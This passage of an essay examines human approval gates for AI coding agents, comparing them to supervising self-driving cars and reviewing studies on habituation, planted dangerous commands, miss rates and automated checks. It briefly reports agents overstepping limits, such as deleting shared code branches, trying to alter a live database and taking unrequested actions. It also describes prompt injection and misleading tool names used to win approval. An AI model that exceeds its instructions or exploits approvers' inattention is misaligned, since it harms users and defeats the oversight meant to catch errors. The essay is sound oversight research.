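| Remote assistance | A user whose agent stops to ask a question | Answer correctly |
| Test operator | A trained reviewer who checks the agent's work | Find mistakes as a paid duty |

An approval gate is closest to remote assistance, but it has the advantage that the type of action can trigger it. A Waymo can't request help with a work zone it hasn't recognised. A gate that covers every deletion will stop an agent before it deletes files, even if the agent has wrongly classed them as rubbish with high confidence.

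Agents that decide for themselves when to ask lose this advantage. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Claude Code seems to do somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the company cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

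Test operators resemble reviewers less closely, because a reviewer usually has time to think. People also have more chances to catch an agent's mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers restrict agents in advance, plan with them, watch them work and review the results afterwards. A motorist can do some of this, but reviewing a drive afterwards is too late to prevent a crash.

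### A gate waits for an answer, and a car doesn't

The largest difference is that an agent waiting for approval does nothing until someone answers, while a car keeps moving even if its driver hasn't noticed an obstacle. The approver can therefore take time to reread the command and look up what it does.

The takeover problem therefore disappears, but the approver still has to pay attention, notice that something is wrong, understand it and decide to refuse.

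The Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle mostly failed by waiting for the car to act, but at an approval gate a careless person fails by pressing a button. Work stops until they press it, so they have a reason to approve every time, and after hundreds of harmless prompts they may do so out of habit. Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar problem when they copied down readings without taking them in.

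Once users turn off the approval step, they again have the job of a supervising driver. They have to notice a problem and take over in time, which is hard because software can delete a folder faster than a person can read its name.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, by Anthropic's count in August 2026. An earlier figure was 93%. These high rates don't prove that users approve prompts without checking them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

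Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users examine plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, but a user may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and they have no such reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

The evidence that users want fewer prompts is clearer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule letting shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry.

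Experience changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

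The interruption rate can't show whether experienced users pay more attention, because most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise as users switched to automatic approval, even if they paid no more attention. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

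Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoided that last problem by following the same people over time. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 programmers, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and requests for changes fell by half.

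In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming lenient about everything. But the agents' code may have improved, and nobody measured its quality. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit, since a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agent would keep inspecting as closely. But I would also expect fewer comments if the code had improved.

 

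The statistical model attributes the change to reviewers' experience rather than the date, but it can't separate the two well because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass.

### Whether reviewers catch a planted mistake

Approval rates can't reveal a miss rate unless someone knows which actions were wrong. Three studies from 2026 solved this by planting the mistakes.

The largest study is Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after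 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed. They caught six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on a real project, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default. Some of the apparent decline over a session may not be real, because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

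Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the checks provided, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

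Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They did some checking of their own in 65 cases, but a targeted check produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and they misread that evidence in five of those. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix, so asking approvers whether they checked properly is a poor way to find out.

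Yan's study used everyday tasks instead of code. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

| Study | Planted problem | How common it was | Share caught |
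|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in code | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| Yan | Action beyond the request | Seven actions in 18 | 59.6% |

People caught fewer mistakes where mistakes were rarer, as the expectation account of vigilance predicts. But the studies differ in so many other ways that rarity may not be the reason. Some of Yan's participants may also have wanted the extra actions. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21% of the time. Whether an agent's action is a mistake can depend on what the user wanted, which isn't true of a car running a red light.

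Unlimited time doesn't help people much if they don't use it. Anthropic's testers could take as long as they liked, but they missed 86% of the dangerous commands, a much higher failure rate than that of the Volvo drivers, 28% of whom hit the obstacle.

Seeing a failure may briefly help people catch the next defect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing their results halfway through. The feedback may have helped, as in Mackworth's experiments, or they may have improved with practice.

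Agents make it much easier to measure a miss rate. A company can show an approver a harmful command and make sure it never runs, whereas a carmaker can't put fake obstacles on a motorway. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes running similar tests and recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse. Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system, but approvers might benefit from a little more distrust.

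### Whether the approver can judge the action

A driver who looks up can usually recognise a concrete barricade, but an approver may read every word of a prompt and still not know what the proposed action will do. For example, a command to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the command's effect. Some reports fell into both groups. Better monitoring of the approver's attention, like that used for drivers, wouldn't help with an uninformative prompt, because the approver is already looking at it.

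Skill matters too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Coding agents let beginners produce programs that they couldn't have written and may not be able to check. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI can erode the skills that oversight needs. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators. In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents ask users to authorise actions, not just evaluate results.

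### Undoing mistakes, and keeping up with them

Some authors think the comparison with cars makes agents seem harder to control than they are. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* points out that a company can confine an agent to one folder or to a separate virtual computer, where it can't damage anything else. Most actions then need no approval. A car's operational design domain is a weaker kind of confinement, because other people still use the roads inside it.

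Programmers can also restore an earlier version of their code, while nobody can undo a crash. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (2026), a blog post, accepts this difference but warns that feeling as if mistakes are "no big deal" is the problem. Restoring code doesn't retrieve a leaked password or an email sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. An AI model classified the sample, and Anthropic could not always tell whether the actions were real or part of a test.

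The number of decisions is a bigger problem for agents than for cars. Some users would face hundreds of prompts in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer, and recommends matching human oversight to each action's risk and reversibility.

But cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. Yan had a second group answer only the ten prompts that an AI model had judged worth asking about, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask" as the rule, then said yes when asked. All three groups felt similarly in control. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so they are weak evidence on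 whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue over a working day.

### When someone wants the approver to say yes

Road hazards are rarely disguised on purpose, but threats to an AI agent can be. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Yan notes that a malicious tool could also have a misleading name or description, so even a careful approver might agree to one action while the tool performs another.

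Miss rates for ordinary mistakes could understate how often people would miss an attack, because an attacker can choose the command that people are most likely to approve. Automated defences can be strong against such attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated reviewer. The test didn't include human approvers, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse.

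### What an approver adds: an illustration

The formula from the discussion of driverless cars, harm = r × m + h, also applies to agents. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and five of them would do serious harm if nobody stopped them. The table uses the miss rates from Anthropic's experiment and leaves out h, the harm the person adds.

| Backup | Share missed | Harmful actions that go ahead |
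|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0 |
| Person approves everything | 86% | 4.3 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 4.8 |
| Automated check only | 11% | 0.55 |
| Automated check and person | 10% | 0.52 |

Without an automated check, the person prevents about 0.7 harmful actions. Removing the person would make the agent safer only if they caused more harm than that, for instance by giving wrong answers, as Waymo's remote assistant did about the school bus. With the check, the person prevents only about 0.03, so one harmful mistake by the person in 350,000 actions would cancel the benefit.

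Approvals also take up the person's time. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, so 10,000 approvals would take 22 hours. If the gate covered only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, the person would make 80 decisions in 11 minutes. If all five harmful actions were among those 80, one prompt in 16 would concern a harmful action, instead of one in 2,000. A person who caught half of them would let 2.5 go ahead, fewer than if they had been asked about every action and approved them at the rate in the table. But this depends on the gate correctly classifying actions as irreversible, and it would miss any harm done by a series of steps that each look reversible.

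The automated check may also do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic says replacing careful manual review with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The formula also holds only if adding an approval gate doesn't change the agent's work. Uber's test car was allowed to be a worse machine because an operator sat in it, and a company with an approval gate might likewise give an agent access to systems that would otherwise be off limits.

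### No crash record for agents

Researchers can at least compare airbag crashes per million miles for cars. Agents have no counterpart to the Standing General Order and no human benchmark. Nobody knows how often an ordinary programmer deletes the wrong database, so it is hard to say whether an agent that does so once in 100,000 tasks is dangerous.

In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people may choose manual approval when their work is riskier, just as drivers choose automation on easier roads.

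The reporting rules now under discussion wouldn't provide the equivalent of a crash count for AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic voluntarily reports how much of its AI research is automated, and that a California state agency has recommended making similar reports mandatory. Such reports would show how much work agents do, which is closer to mileage.

Even mileage has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. An agent that splits a job into 200 small commands will have a lower rate of harm per action than one that does the same job, with the same mistakes, in 20. Measuring harm per task would avoid that problem, but tasks vary widely in size, from renaming a file to rebuilding a company's payment system.
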